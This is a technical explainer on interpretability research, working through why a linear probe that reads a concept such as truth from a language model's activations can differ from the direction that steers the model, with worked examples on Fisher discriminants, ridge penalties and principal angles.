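# Why a single linear probe can miss a concept that an intervention recovers

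## What does a linear probe measure, and what does an intervention measure?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether that activity carries information about a concept, such as whether a statement is true or a review is positive. In an intervention, researchers change the internal activity while the network runs and record what happens to the output. Researchers often combine the two techniques. They train a probe, take the direction along which it separates the two kinds of example, and shift the network's activity along that direction to change its behaviour. This sometimes works well, but in a number of published cases it works poorly even though the probe is accurate, and a different edit to the same activity works much better.

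*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probing, the older of the two methods, peaked between 2016 and 2019. Researchers tested whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer of a network, and compiled a long list of what they found. The survey adds that researchers still need to think carefully about what follows from the presence of information in a network. That caution applies fully when a probe succeeds but the matching edit fails.

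### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it at a given layer as the token's input embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer. Attention blocks move information between tokens, while feed-forward blocks work on one token at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

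An activation is the network's vector at one layer and one token position. In LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta used in several experiments below, it has 5,120 entries. A concept may not correspond to any single entry, so researchers look for directions, meaning fixed weighted combinations of all the entries. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so an activation in the middle of the network contains a lot of information, and later layers may use only some of it.

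### A probe for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) assembled lists of simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They ran the statements through LLaMA-2 models and recorded the activation at the full stop. For LLaMA-2-13B, they recorded it at layer 15, where each statement's activation is a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. This gives one cloud of points for the true statements and another for the false ones.

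A linear probe for truth is a weight vector w, called the probe direction, with as many entries as the activation h. The probe multiplies w and h entry by entry and sums the products to get the score w·h. Training adjusts w until true statements tend to score higher than false ones, and a logistic function usually converts the score into a probability. Moving the activation any distance at right angles to w does not change the score.

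Researchers test the probe on examples it wasn't trained on and report accuracy or AUROC. Chance accuracy is 50% if the classes are equal in size. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, and chance is 0.5.

The mean difference, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, is another direction computed from the same activations. It is the average activation of the true statements minus the average for the false ones, and it takes less compute than a probe because it needs no training. It generally differs in direction from w, because a trained probe also accounts for how activations vary among statements with the same label.

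A single direction may not be enough to represent a concept. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a truth probe on part of a language model, then trained a second probe whose weight vector had to be at right angles to that of the first. The second probe still did better than chance, and they concluded that truth occupies a subspace, which is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions. The number of independent directions is the subspace's rank, so a line has rank one and a plane has rank two.

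Projection splits an activation into the part that lies in a subspace and the part perpendicular to it. For a toy activation h = (2, 1) and a unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product u·h is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the component of h along u is 2u = (1.2, 1.6). The remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is perpendicular to u. For a subspace with more than one dimension, the component of h inside it is Ph, where P = UUᵀ and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

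### Three ways to intervene

Steering adds a vector to the activation while the model runs: h′ = h + av, where v is the direction and a is the strength. With a = 3 along u, the toy activation becomes (3.8, 3.4) and its reading along u rises from 2 to 5. In the running example, a researcher adds a "truth" vector while the model processes a false statement, then checks whether the model labels the statement as true. The strength matters because a large enough vector in almost any direction will change something. Sadeghi and Becker scale the added vector to the length of the activation and measure its side effect by how much it shifts the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences.

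Ablation removes the component along a direction or in a subspace by computing h′ = h − Ph. The toy activation becomes (0.8, −0.6), whose reading along u is zero. For the statement about Chicago, ablation tests whether the model can still answer correctly without whatever lay along the truth direction. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) compares ablation with lesion studies in neuroscience. It treats a drop in performance as evidence that the model needed the removed activity. For evidence that the activity is sufficient, it calls for a further experiment in which the researcher restores the activity and performance recovers. It classes prediction accuracy alone as correlation.

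An interchange intervention takes its replacement values from another input. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two worked examples, followed by the statement about Chicago and the words "This statement is:". A second prompt was identical except that it had Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. They ran the Toronto prompt and stored its activations. Then they ran the Chicago prompt, replaced the activation at one layer and token position with the stored activation from the same place, let the model finish, and recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next token. They repeated this at every layer and position and found three regions where the replacement had a large effect on this difference. The first was over the city name and probably represented the city. The second was over the last word of the statement and its full stop. The third was at the end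 of the prompt, where the activations already decoded to words like "true". Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction in the second region.

Swapping the whole activation shows where the relevant information is but not along which direction it lies. For that, one swaps only the component in a chosen subspace and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = h − Ph + Ph_source

If the toy activation's twin has a reading of 3 along u, the swap produces (2.6, 1.8), which also has a reading of 3, and leaves the part at right angles to u unchanged. Distributed alignment search uses this edit and learns by gradient descent which subspace to swap. Unlike steering, interchange does not require choosing a strength, because the inserted component is one that the model produced for some input.

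### Which direction answers which question

An accurate probe shows that a linear score can recover the concept from the activation. The vector that defines this score is the probe direction.

The mean difference vector measures how the average activation changes with the concept, which is separate from how well a direction sorts individual examples. For instance, true statements can lie on average two units further along some direction than false ones, even if topic and wording scatter the individual statements so widely that the direction is nearly useless for sorting them.

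A researcher can compute both quantities from stored activations alone, but has to run the later layers to find out whether they respond to a direction.

Let f(h) be the output of interest, here log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE), as a function of the activation at the full stop. Its gradient g is the sensitivity direction: the direction in which a small change of the activation raises f fastest. For a small push of strength a along v,

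f(h + av) ≈ f(h) + a(g·v).

So a push at right angles to g has almost no effect on the output, no matter how well a probe reads the concept along the direction of the push. This approximation holds only for small pushes. Because g differs from one statement to the next, a single sensitivity direction for a whole dataset is some kind of average.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) approximates this response more roughly. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to the steering vector, skipping the layers in between, and treats the result as the change in the model's output. Across 24 controlled concept families, a measure of how well a concept aligns with the output, calculated this way, predicted how well the mean difference steered. The approximation ignores what the skipped layers do with the added vector, and there are many such layers when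 the vector is added early in the network.

### Where the puzzle came from

Four reports from 2023 and 2024 put the problem on the table, and they did not all make the same comparison.

Li and colleagues tried to make LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed around common human misconceptions. They trained a separate probe on each attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention block). The best probe distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, while many others did no better than chance. They then steered the heads with the most accurate probes and scored the model's answers for being both truthful and informative. The unmodified model scored 30.5%. Steering in a random direction raised the score to 31.2%, steering along the probe weights raised it to 34.8%, and steering along the difference between the mean activations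 for true and false answers raised it to 42.3%. Some of the mean difference's advantage may have come from a stronger intervention. Although they tuned the strength separately for each direction, the mean difference changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text more than the probe weights did, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.27 against 0.06.

Zou and colleagues warn that what works for reading a representation may not work for controlling it. They conclude that a reading method deserves more trust if it also allows control, because the evidence is then causal.

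The widest gap appeared in *The Geometry of Truth*. Marks and Tegmark trained several kinds of probe on statements about cities, then used them to steer the model on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They scored each intervention from 0, for no effect, to 1, where the model labels false statements as true with the confidence it gives to true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the weights of a logistic-regression probe scored 0.13 and the mean difference scored 0.77, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58. Vector length again complicates the comparison. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same score on its own probe as the average true statement. Geometrically, this means the logistic-regression vector is never longer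 than the mean difference and is usually shorter.

Marks and Tegmark also took the mean difference between likely and unlikely text from a dataset with no factual content. It scored 0.70 when they used it to steer truth in the 13B model, but as a truth classifier it fell below chance on some of the other datasets. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 among the Spanish statements, which may partly explain this puzzle, but they left the question open.

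In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared two sets of probe weights but did not test a mean difference. They probed the chat version of LLaMA-2-13B for its representation of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The "reading" probes used the activation at the last token of a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", which was appended to the conversation. The "control" probes used the activation at the last token of the user's own message. The reading probes were slightly more accurate on all four attributes (98% against 96% for age, for instance), but the control probes steered the model better on all four. GPT-4 judged whether the model's answers to 30 questions about each attribute had changed in the intended way. Steering succeeded 117 times out of 120 with the control probes and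 105 times with the reading probes. That difference is modest, and for socioeconomic status it is a single question.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, collected these four reports and named the pattern the predict/control discrepancy. They noted that a linear probe can easily pick up correlations that play no causal role, so they did not find the discrepancy shocking in itself. But they proposed feature multiplicity as a further cause, meaning that a network might have several distinct vectors for one concept.

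Wattenberg and Viégas give an example about toxic language. In it, a layer only adds to each token's vector a rotated copy of the previous token's vector: t′ᵢ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁, where A is the rotation. If v represents toxicity before this layer, then after it v represents the toxicity of the current token, and its "echo" Av represents that of the previous token. A probe trained on many tokens may learn v + Av, while a probe trained only on the last token of each prompt, perhaps a harmless function word, may learn Av alone. Both probes can be accurate. But the next token may depend more on the current token's toxicity than on the previous token's. The best edit would then subtract v and Av in unequal amounts, which neither probe provides. Wattenberg and Viégas called this analysis speculative and did not test it on a trained network. It is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that the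 choice of token changed which probe steered well, but so are many other explanations.

Other researchers adopted the name. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) cite the discrepancy as one reason interpretation and control remain poorly connected, and argue that researchers should judge interpretability methods by whether interventions based on them succeed. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) applies the same question to layers instead of directions. It reports that in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a multimodal model, probe accuracy peaks at layer 27 and the steering effect peaks at layer 20.

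When a probe reads a concept accurately but edits along its direction barely change the output, the network may not use the concept at all, or it may use it through another small subspace that the probe direction misses. How can we tell these cases apart and find the subspace if it exists? If an edit in that subspace works, how can we know that it reveals something the network was already doing?

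## Why can the best direction for reading a concept differ from the one that changes it?

A probe direction and a good edit can differ even in a network that uses the concept very simply. To read a concept well, a probe has to account for everything else that varies among activations with the same label, so its weights depend on that variation, whereas an edit only has to move the activation in a way that later layers respond to. Errors in estimating the probe from limited data can make the two differ more.

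### The Fisher discriminant

Write m for the mean difference (Δμ in the previous section) and S for the within-class covariance. S is a matrix whose diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates among examples with the same label, and whose other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. Take a toy network whose activations have two coordinates, with

m = (1, 10) and S = diag(1, 100).

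True statements then lie on average 1 unit further along the first coordinate than false ones, and 10 units further along the second. Within each class, the two coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. Assume also that both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped).

A probe with weights w gives the two classes average scores that differ by w·m, and the scores within each class have variance wᵀSw. The Fisher discriminant is the w that makes (w·m)²/(wᵀSw) as large as possible:

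w = S⁻¹m.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation makes the activations spread equally in all directions, so the best direction for telling the classes apart is then the line between their means. In the example, the rescaled mean difference is (1, 1). Applying these weights to the rescaled coordinates gives the score h₁ + h₂/10, so w = (1, 0.1) in the original coordinates. Each entry of m is divided by its coordinate's standard deviation twice, once in rescaling the mean difference and once in rescaling the activation, which amounts to dividing by the variance.

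The second coordinate carries most of the shift between the classes, but the probe gives it a tenth of the first coordinate's weight because its values are large. The two coordinates still contribute equally to the average gap of 2 between the classes' scores, with 1 × 1 from the first and 0.1 × 10 from the second.

The angle between the directions is still wide. Their dot product is 2 and their lengths are 1.005 and 10.05, so the cosine is 0.198 and the angle is 78.6 degrees. For Gaussian classes, AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the class averages in standard deviations of the score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Along w, d is 1.41 and AUROC is 0.84. Along m, d is 1.01 and AUROC is 0.76, the same to two decimals as reading the second coordinate alone.

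Now suppose that later layers respond only to the second coordinate. A step of length one is (0.995, 0.0995) along w and (0.0995, 0.995) along m, so the step along m moves the output ten times as far. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector to raise its own probe's score by the gap between the class averages. With that scaling, the vector along w is (1.98, 0.198) and the one along m is (1, 10). The vector along m then moves the second coordinate about fifty times as far, with a factor of ten due to its direction and a factor of five due to its greater length.

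The probe in this example isn't badly trained. Sadeghi and Becker note that, for Gaussian classes with equal covariance, no score of any kind has a higher AUROC than the Fisher discriminant. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction under these assumptions, given unlimited data. With fewer examples than dimensions, it can find a different one. If a plane separates the training classes perfectly, then as the penalty shrinks to zero, a logistic probe approaches the plane with the widest margin between them.

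### A truth direction with an unrelated feature

Marks and Tegmark illustrate the problem with hypothetical data in which a network represents truth along one direction and another feature along a second direction that is not perpendicular to the first. The statements vary in this other feature regardless of whether they are true. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to reduce the other feature's interference with the score. The difference between the means of the true and false statements recovers the truth direction, because the other feature has the same average in both groups and cancels out.

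The two-coordinate example fits this explanation if truth lies along (1, 10) and a feature such as the statement's topic varies along the second coordinate. Topic is unrelated to truth here, so there is no spurious correlation that a more careful dataset could remove. The probe gives the second coordinate little weight because topic makes it noisy.

Marks and Tegmark therefore use two versions of their mean-difference probe. When the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, they multiply m by S⁻¹, which gives the Fisher discriminant. On other datasets they use m alone, because the correction requires knowing how the statements being classified vary. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) also tests the corrected version, on a model's choice between conflicting instructions, and reports that this direction separated the classes best but steered poorly.

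The other feature no longer cancels if it correlates with the label. The mean difference m then contains both features, and they can't be separated using m alone. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", Marks and Tegmark suggest that a network might represent how closely the two names are associated. That feature correlates with truth in this dataset and with falsehood in the negated version ("The city of Paris is not in France"), so training on both should cancel it. When they added the negated statements, the mean difference's steering score on the Spanish statements rose from 0.77 to 0.85 in the 13B model.

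### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and mapped the weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a filter from a pattern in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the recorded channels, as a probe does. A pattern describes the size and sign of each channel's change when the signal changes.

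The simplest case has two channels. The first records the signal plus a strong disturbance such as a heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and the second records only the disturbance, x₂ = d. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best filter is (1, −1). This filter weights the second channel as heavily as the first, although the second contains no signal. The pattern, which describes how the signal affects each channel, is (1, 0). Using the filter as an edit to increase the signal would therefore also lower the second channel, which the signal doesn't affect.

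In a slightly harder case, the class means differ only in the first channel, but noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel gets twice the weight of the first even though it has no class information on its own. The weighted score correlates with the label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. The best direction for reading a concept can therefore have a large weight on a coordinate that the concept doesn't change, and in the truth example it has a small weight on the coordinate that the concept changes most.

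Haufe and colleagues prove that a filter w has a unique corresponding pattern. For a single score, the pattern is

a = Σw / var(w·h),

where Σ is the total covariance of the activations, calculated over both classes together. Σw is the covariance of each coordinate with the score, so a gives the average change in each coordinate when the score rises by one. For the Fisher discriminant, this pattern points along the mean difference. If a share π of the examples are true, the total covariance is the within-class part plus a part caused by the gap between the means:

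Σ = S + π(1 − π)mmᵀ.

Multiplying by w = S⁻¹m gives

Σw = (1 + π(1 − π)mᵀS⁻¹m)m,

which is a number times m. In the example with equal classes, the number is 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. The total covariance has rows (1.25, 2.5) and (2.5, 125), and multiplying it by (1, 0.1) does give (1.5, 15). The score's variance is 3, so the pattern is (0.5, 5). An activation that scores one unit higher tends to lie half a unit further along the first coordinate and five units further along the second.

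Haufe and colleagues show that the pattern for a least-squares probe on two classes reduces to the covariance between each channel and the label, so computing it doesn't require the probe's weights. For a yes-or-no label, this covariance is proportional to the difference between the class means. The pattern need not match the mean difference exactly for logistic or regularised probes. The filter and the pattern point the same way only if multiplying by the activation covariance Σ leaves the filter's direction unchanged, for example when activations vary equally in every direction.

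A filter can be badly misleading even when there is plenty of data. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels containing a weak signal, a strong distractor and noise, with 1,000 samples in each of 100 datasets. The weights of an unregularised classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern, while the patterns recovered from the classifiers correlated at 0.96 to 0.99. All the classifiers put large weights on one corner of the channel grid where there was no signal. These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test.

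Like the mean difference, the pattern comes from recorded data alone, so it can't show whether later layers respond to it. The pattern will also include any feature that correlates with the concept.

### How wide can the angle get?

The dot product of w and m is mᵀS⁻¹m. This is positive whenever S is invertible and m isn't zero, so the Fisher discriminant and the mean difference never form a right angle. They can come very close to one. Let k be the condition number of S, which is its largest variance along any direction divided by its smallest. The cosine of the angle between w and m is then at least

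2√k / (1 + k).

Two coordinates show where this comes from. Let S = diag(1, k) and m = (1, b), so that w = (1, b/k). The cosine is

(1 + b²/k) / (√(1 + b²) √(1 + b²/k²)).

If b is very small or very large, m and w both lie almost along the same axis, so the cosine is close to one. The cosine is smallest at b = √k, where the two coordinates separate the classes equally well relative to their noise. Substituting this value gives the bound. The Kantorovich inequality, a standard result about positive matrices, extends it to any number of dimensions.

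| Condition number k | Smallest cosine | Widest angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0° |
| 10 | 0.575 | 54.9° |
| 100 | 0.198 | 78.6° |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 88.9° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 89.9° |

The example has k = 100 and b = 10, so 78.6 degrees is the widest angle that its covariance allows. This is only the worst case, because even with a very large k, w and m point in the same direction if the mean difference lies along a single principal direction of S.

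An estimate of S from real activations is often not invertible, because researchers have fewer examples than dimensions. Some directions then have a within-class variance of exactly zero in the sample, and S⁻¹ doesn't exist. Sadeghi and Becker get round this by adding a constant to every variance:

w_λ ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹m,

where I is the identity matrix. A large λ makes the variances nearly equal and brings w_λ close to m. As λ shrinks to zero with a singular S, w_λ approaches the part of m that lies outside all the directions in which the sample varies within its classes. That limit is no longer the Fisher discriminant. It depends on which directions the sample happened to cover, and the lower bound on the cosine no longer applies to it.

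### Quiet directions and the ridge penalty

So far the probe has used the true means and covariance. In practice these have to be estimated, and the estimation errors matter most along directions in which activations barely vary. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyze this effect for ridge regression, which predicts a numerical target by least squares with an added penalty equal to λ times the squared length of the weight vector.

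They first subtract the averages from the activations and the target. They then describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. Since the coordinates are uncorrelated, the squared error has no terms that combine the weights of two different components, and they can solve for each weight separately. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j along one component, fⱼ its target, and β the weight. The quantity to minimise is

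Σⱼ(βzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λβ².

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β(Σⱼzⱼ² + λ) = Σⱼzⱼfⱼ. Dividing both sides by the number of examples n gives

β = covariance / (variance + λ/n).

The covariance is between the coordinate and the target, and the variance is the coordinate's. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0.

If a component is unrelated to the target in the whole population, its covariance with the target in a sample of n examples still won't be exactly zero. It will typically be around σσ_f/√n, where σ is the component's standard deviation and σ_f is the target's. Ordinary least squares divides this covariance by σ², giving a weight of around σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. With a ridge penalty λ, the denominator can't fall below λ/n, so the weight goes to zero as σ does.

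Suppose we add a third coordinate to the example, unrelated to truth and with a standard deviation of 0.01. In a sample of 100 true and 100 false statements, chance will typically make its two class averages differ by about 0.0014. The Fisher formula divides this difference by the coordinate's variance, 0.0001, which gives a weight of 14. If the other estimates are exact, the probe direction is (1, 0.1, 14), and the third coordinate accounts for over 99% of its squared length.

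The probe's AUROC stays at 0.84 because the third coordinate varies so little that it adds only about 0.14 to a score whose standard deviation within each class is 1.41 without it. But an edit along the same vector barely changes the first two coordinates. The vector is now 89.2 degrees from the mean difference, up from 78.6 degrees.

Ridge regression on a true/false label gives the direction (S + (λ/n)I)⁻¹m, the family of directions that Sadeghi and Becker use. The table below shows the effects of the penalty λ in the three-coordinate example. The last two columns show how far a step of length one moves each of the first two coordinates.

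| λ/n | Direction | AUROC | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.1, 14) | 0.84 | 0.071 | 0.007 |
| 1 | (1, 0.2, 0.003) | 0.83 | 0.981 | 0.194 |
| 10 | (1, 1, 0.002) | 0.78 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Very large | (1, 10, 0.001) | 0.76 | 0.100 | 0.995 |

A small penalty removes nearly all the weight on the third coordinate and only slightly reduces the probe's accuracy. Raising the penalty further moves the direction toward m, which improves steering if later layers respond to the second coordinate. If they respond to the first, it makes steering worse, and the best of these four penalties is 1. The right penalty for steering therefore depends on the network, and Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing it by testing interventions. In Llama-2-7B, the probe they selected this way steered far better than the ordinary least squares probe.

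The division can inflate more than sampling noise. Emneby and colleagues also studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process, for which they could calculate the correct prediction after any sequence. They fitted the probe to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling error. Ordinary least squares decoded the target almost perfectly, but steering with it had virtually no effect. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the squared weight. They don't claim to know why such low-variance directions covary with the target, though at that size rounding error may be part of the answer.

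Testing a probe on new examples catches some of these failures, because a chance covariance usually doesn't repeat, but it didn't catch this one. When Emneby and colleagues held out part of the data from the small transformer, ordinary least squares still predicted that part better than the ridge probe that steered well.

Ridge can bring a filter closer to the true pattern, but Haufe and colleagues warn that regularisation doesn't turn a filter into a pattern. In their simulation, a penalty on squared weights raised the filter's correlation with the true pattern from 0.44 to 0.76, still well below that of the recovered patterns. They chose the penalty's strength for predictive accuracy, and the table shows why that choice can leave the filter far from m. Ridge also doesn't guarantee that the remaining weight is on directions the network uses. A network could rely on a direction along which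 activations vary very little, and the penalty would shrink the weight there too.

### The direction that the output responds to

Adding a small step v to the activation changes the output by about g·v, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. This gradient depends on the later layers, but w and m do not.

In the example, the mean difference m worked well for steering because we assumed g = (0, 1), which is almost parallel to m. With g = (1, 0), a step along the original two-coordinate probe direction w would move the output ten times as far as an equal step along m. With g = (1, 1), a step of length one raises the output by 1.09 along either w or m, and by 1.41 along g. With g = (−1, 1), a step of length one along m raises the output by 0.90 and the same step along w lowers it by 0.90, so steering with an accurate probe would push the output the wrong way.

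If the output is a linear function of the activation, adding the mean difference m is guaranteed to push the output in the right direction whenever the average output is higher for true statements than for false ones. This is because g·m equals the difference between those two averages. In the last case the difference is 9, so adding m to a false statement's activation raises the output by 9. The probe direction doesn't have this guarantee, and m loses it in an actual network, where the response is only approximately linear.

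Sadeghi and Becker tested the stronger assumption that the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along m. If so, how well a direction steers depends on its cosine with m and on how hard one can push before disturbing unrelated text. This predicted the shape of their steering curves well. But for sentiment in two of the three models, directions between w and m steered better than predicted, so something perpendicular to m also affected the output. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to m than the best probes were.

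Another method uses the later layers to constrain the probe during training. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes a method that projects the probe's weights back into a subspace with a large downstream effect after each training step. The paper reports that these probes steered much better than ordinary ones, often about as well as the mean difference, while median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

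The gradient has its own weakness because it is defined without reference to the concept. If the output is log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE), a step along g might raise it by making the model more likely to write "TRUE" after any statement. That would be the most efficient edit by this measure, but it wouldn't change the model's representation of whether Chicago is in Canada.

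## What does a right angle between two directions prove?

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. A near-right angle between two directions in a network is therefore weak evidence that they are largely unrelated, though researchers often draw that conclusion. The angle also depends on the coordinates used for the activations, and the network's behaviour doesn't determine which coordinates to use.

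### The angle between random directions

Suppose one unit vector in d dimensions points along the first axis and another points in a random direction. The cosine of the angle between them is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has mean zero, and its standard deviation is therefore 1/√d.

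Activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, have 2,304 entries, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/48, or about 0.021. About 95% of random pairs lie within 2.4 degrees of a right angle.

In the two-coordinate example of the previous section, the probe and the mean difference were 78.6 degrees apart. Their cosine of 0.198 would be 9.5 standard deviations from zero for random directions in Gemma 2 2B, even though the angle looks close to perpendicular. The probe with a badly estimated quiet coordinate was no less accurate, but it was 89.2 degrees from the mean difference, an angle that random directions would easily produce.

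### Principal angles and a matched baseline

Principal angles compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. The next is the smallest such angle among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on.

In practice, one computes all the principal angles at once. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first subspace, and the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the second, then the singular values of UᵀV (the factors by which this matrix stretches its principal directions) are the cosines of the principal angles. Raw probe weights are usually not perpendicular or of length one, so they need orthonormalising first.

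For example, let the first plane contain (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the second (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then UᵀV has 1 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the principal angles are 0 and 53.1 degrees. Any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share a line, so the smaller angle is 0 for every such pair.

*The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) summarises the angles by their mean squared cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. For independent random subspaces of rank k in d dimensions, it averages k/d, because projecting a unit vector onto a random subspace keeps k/d of its squared length on average. For random planes in Gemma 2 2B, the average is 2/2304, or about 0.00087.

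*When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) converts this value into an expected angle of 88.3 degrees. That is actually the angle whose squared cosine equals k/d. The average of the two principal angles is slightly larger, about 88.6 degrees. The smallest principal angle is more sensitive to rank. It is typically about 78 degrees between two random rank-50 subspaces in 4,096 dimensions.

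A simulation avoids these complications. For each of the two subspaces, it fills a matrix that has d rows and as many columns as the subspace's rank with independent normal random numbers, then orthonormalises the columns. It computes the same summary for the two random subspaces that the study reports, whether the smallest angle or the average. It repeats this a thousand times and finds the observed value's percentile among the random ones.

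*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used such a baseline for concepts in two-digit arithmetic, including carries and the digits of the answer, in three language models whose activations have 4,096 entries. A pair of concepts counted as overlapping if its smallest principal angle was more than 10 degrees below the fifth percentile of 1,000 random pairs with the same ranks, after a correction for the number of tests. Between 78% and 91% of pairs met this criterion. Some overlap is to be expected, because many of these concepts determine one another. In 23 × 17, for example, the product 3 × 7 = 21 fixes both the last digit of the answer and the carry.

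Two unrelated directions can look related when their cosine is compared with those of uniformly random directions, because activations usually vary much more along some directions than others. If nearly all the variance were spread evenly over 50 dimensions, the cosine between two independent displacements drawn from the same distribution would have a standard deviation of 1/√50, or about 0.14, however wide the network is. Retraining both probes on shuffled labels gives a baseline that includes this effect and the effects of the training method.

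### Changing coordinates changes the angle

Suppose we replace every activation h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, and have the next layer undo the change before it does anything else. The network computes exactly what it did before. A displacement v, such as a mean difference or a steering vector, becomes Av. For the probe to give every activation its old score, its weights w must become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. The product of the two survives:

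(A⁻ᵀw)·(Av) = wᵀA⁻¹Av = w·v.

Rescaling the activation coordinates can change the angle between a probe w and a displacement v without changing the probe's scores. For example, v = (1, 0) and w = (0.1, 0.995) are 84 degrees apart. If we stretch the second coordinate tenfold, v stays the same, and w must become (0.1, 0.0995) to preserve the scores. An activation (2, 3) becomes (2, 30), and its score is 3.185 both times. The angle is now 45 degrees, but w·v is still 0.1. Shrinking the second coordinate tenfold instead would put w and v 89.4 degrees apart.

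If w·v is positive, some choice of coordinates makes the two vectors parallel. The rescaling in the previous section does this for the Fisher discriminant and the mean difference, so the 78.6-degree angle between them reflected the unequal spread of the activations. A change of coordinates can also give two displacements, or two probes, any angle between 0 and 180 degrees, unless they lie on the same line.

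A right angle between a probe w and a displacement v is the exception, because if w·v is zero in one set of coordinates, it is zero in all of them. The gradient g transforms as a probe does, so g·v is also independent of coordinates.

The coordinates of a transformer's middle layers are not entirely arbitrary, because normalisation divides an activation by its ordinary length and common optimisers treat each coordinate separately. But this doesn't show that angles in those coordinates measure how concepts are related.

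### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) write λ for a language model's final activation and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of word y, which is that word's row in the output matrix. The model gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Multiplying every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A and every λ by A⁻ᵀ can change the angles between directions, but it changes no probability. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so training can't pick out one set of angles as the right one.

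They propose to choose it by meaning. A concept such as male/female has a reading direction γ̄, along which differences such as γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") point. It also has a steering direction λ̄, along which the final activation moves when, for example, "He is the monarch of England," is changed to "She is the monarch of England," in the input. Adding λ̄ to the activation changes the concept's probability without affecting concepts that can vary independently of it. In this section's terms, γ̄ is a probe and λ̄ is a displacement.

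Male/female and English/French can vary independently, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English/French and English/Russian can't. An inner product is a rule for lengths and angles, and it has the form xᵀMy for some matrix M. It is a causal inner product if the reading directions of all independently variable concepts are perpendicular under it. Park, Choe and Veitch prove that, given enough such concepts, it also converts reading into steering:

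λ̄ = Mγ̄, up to length.

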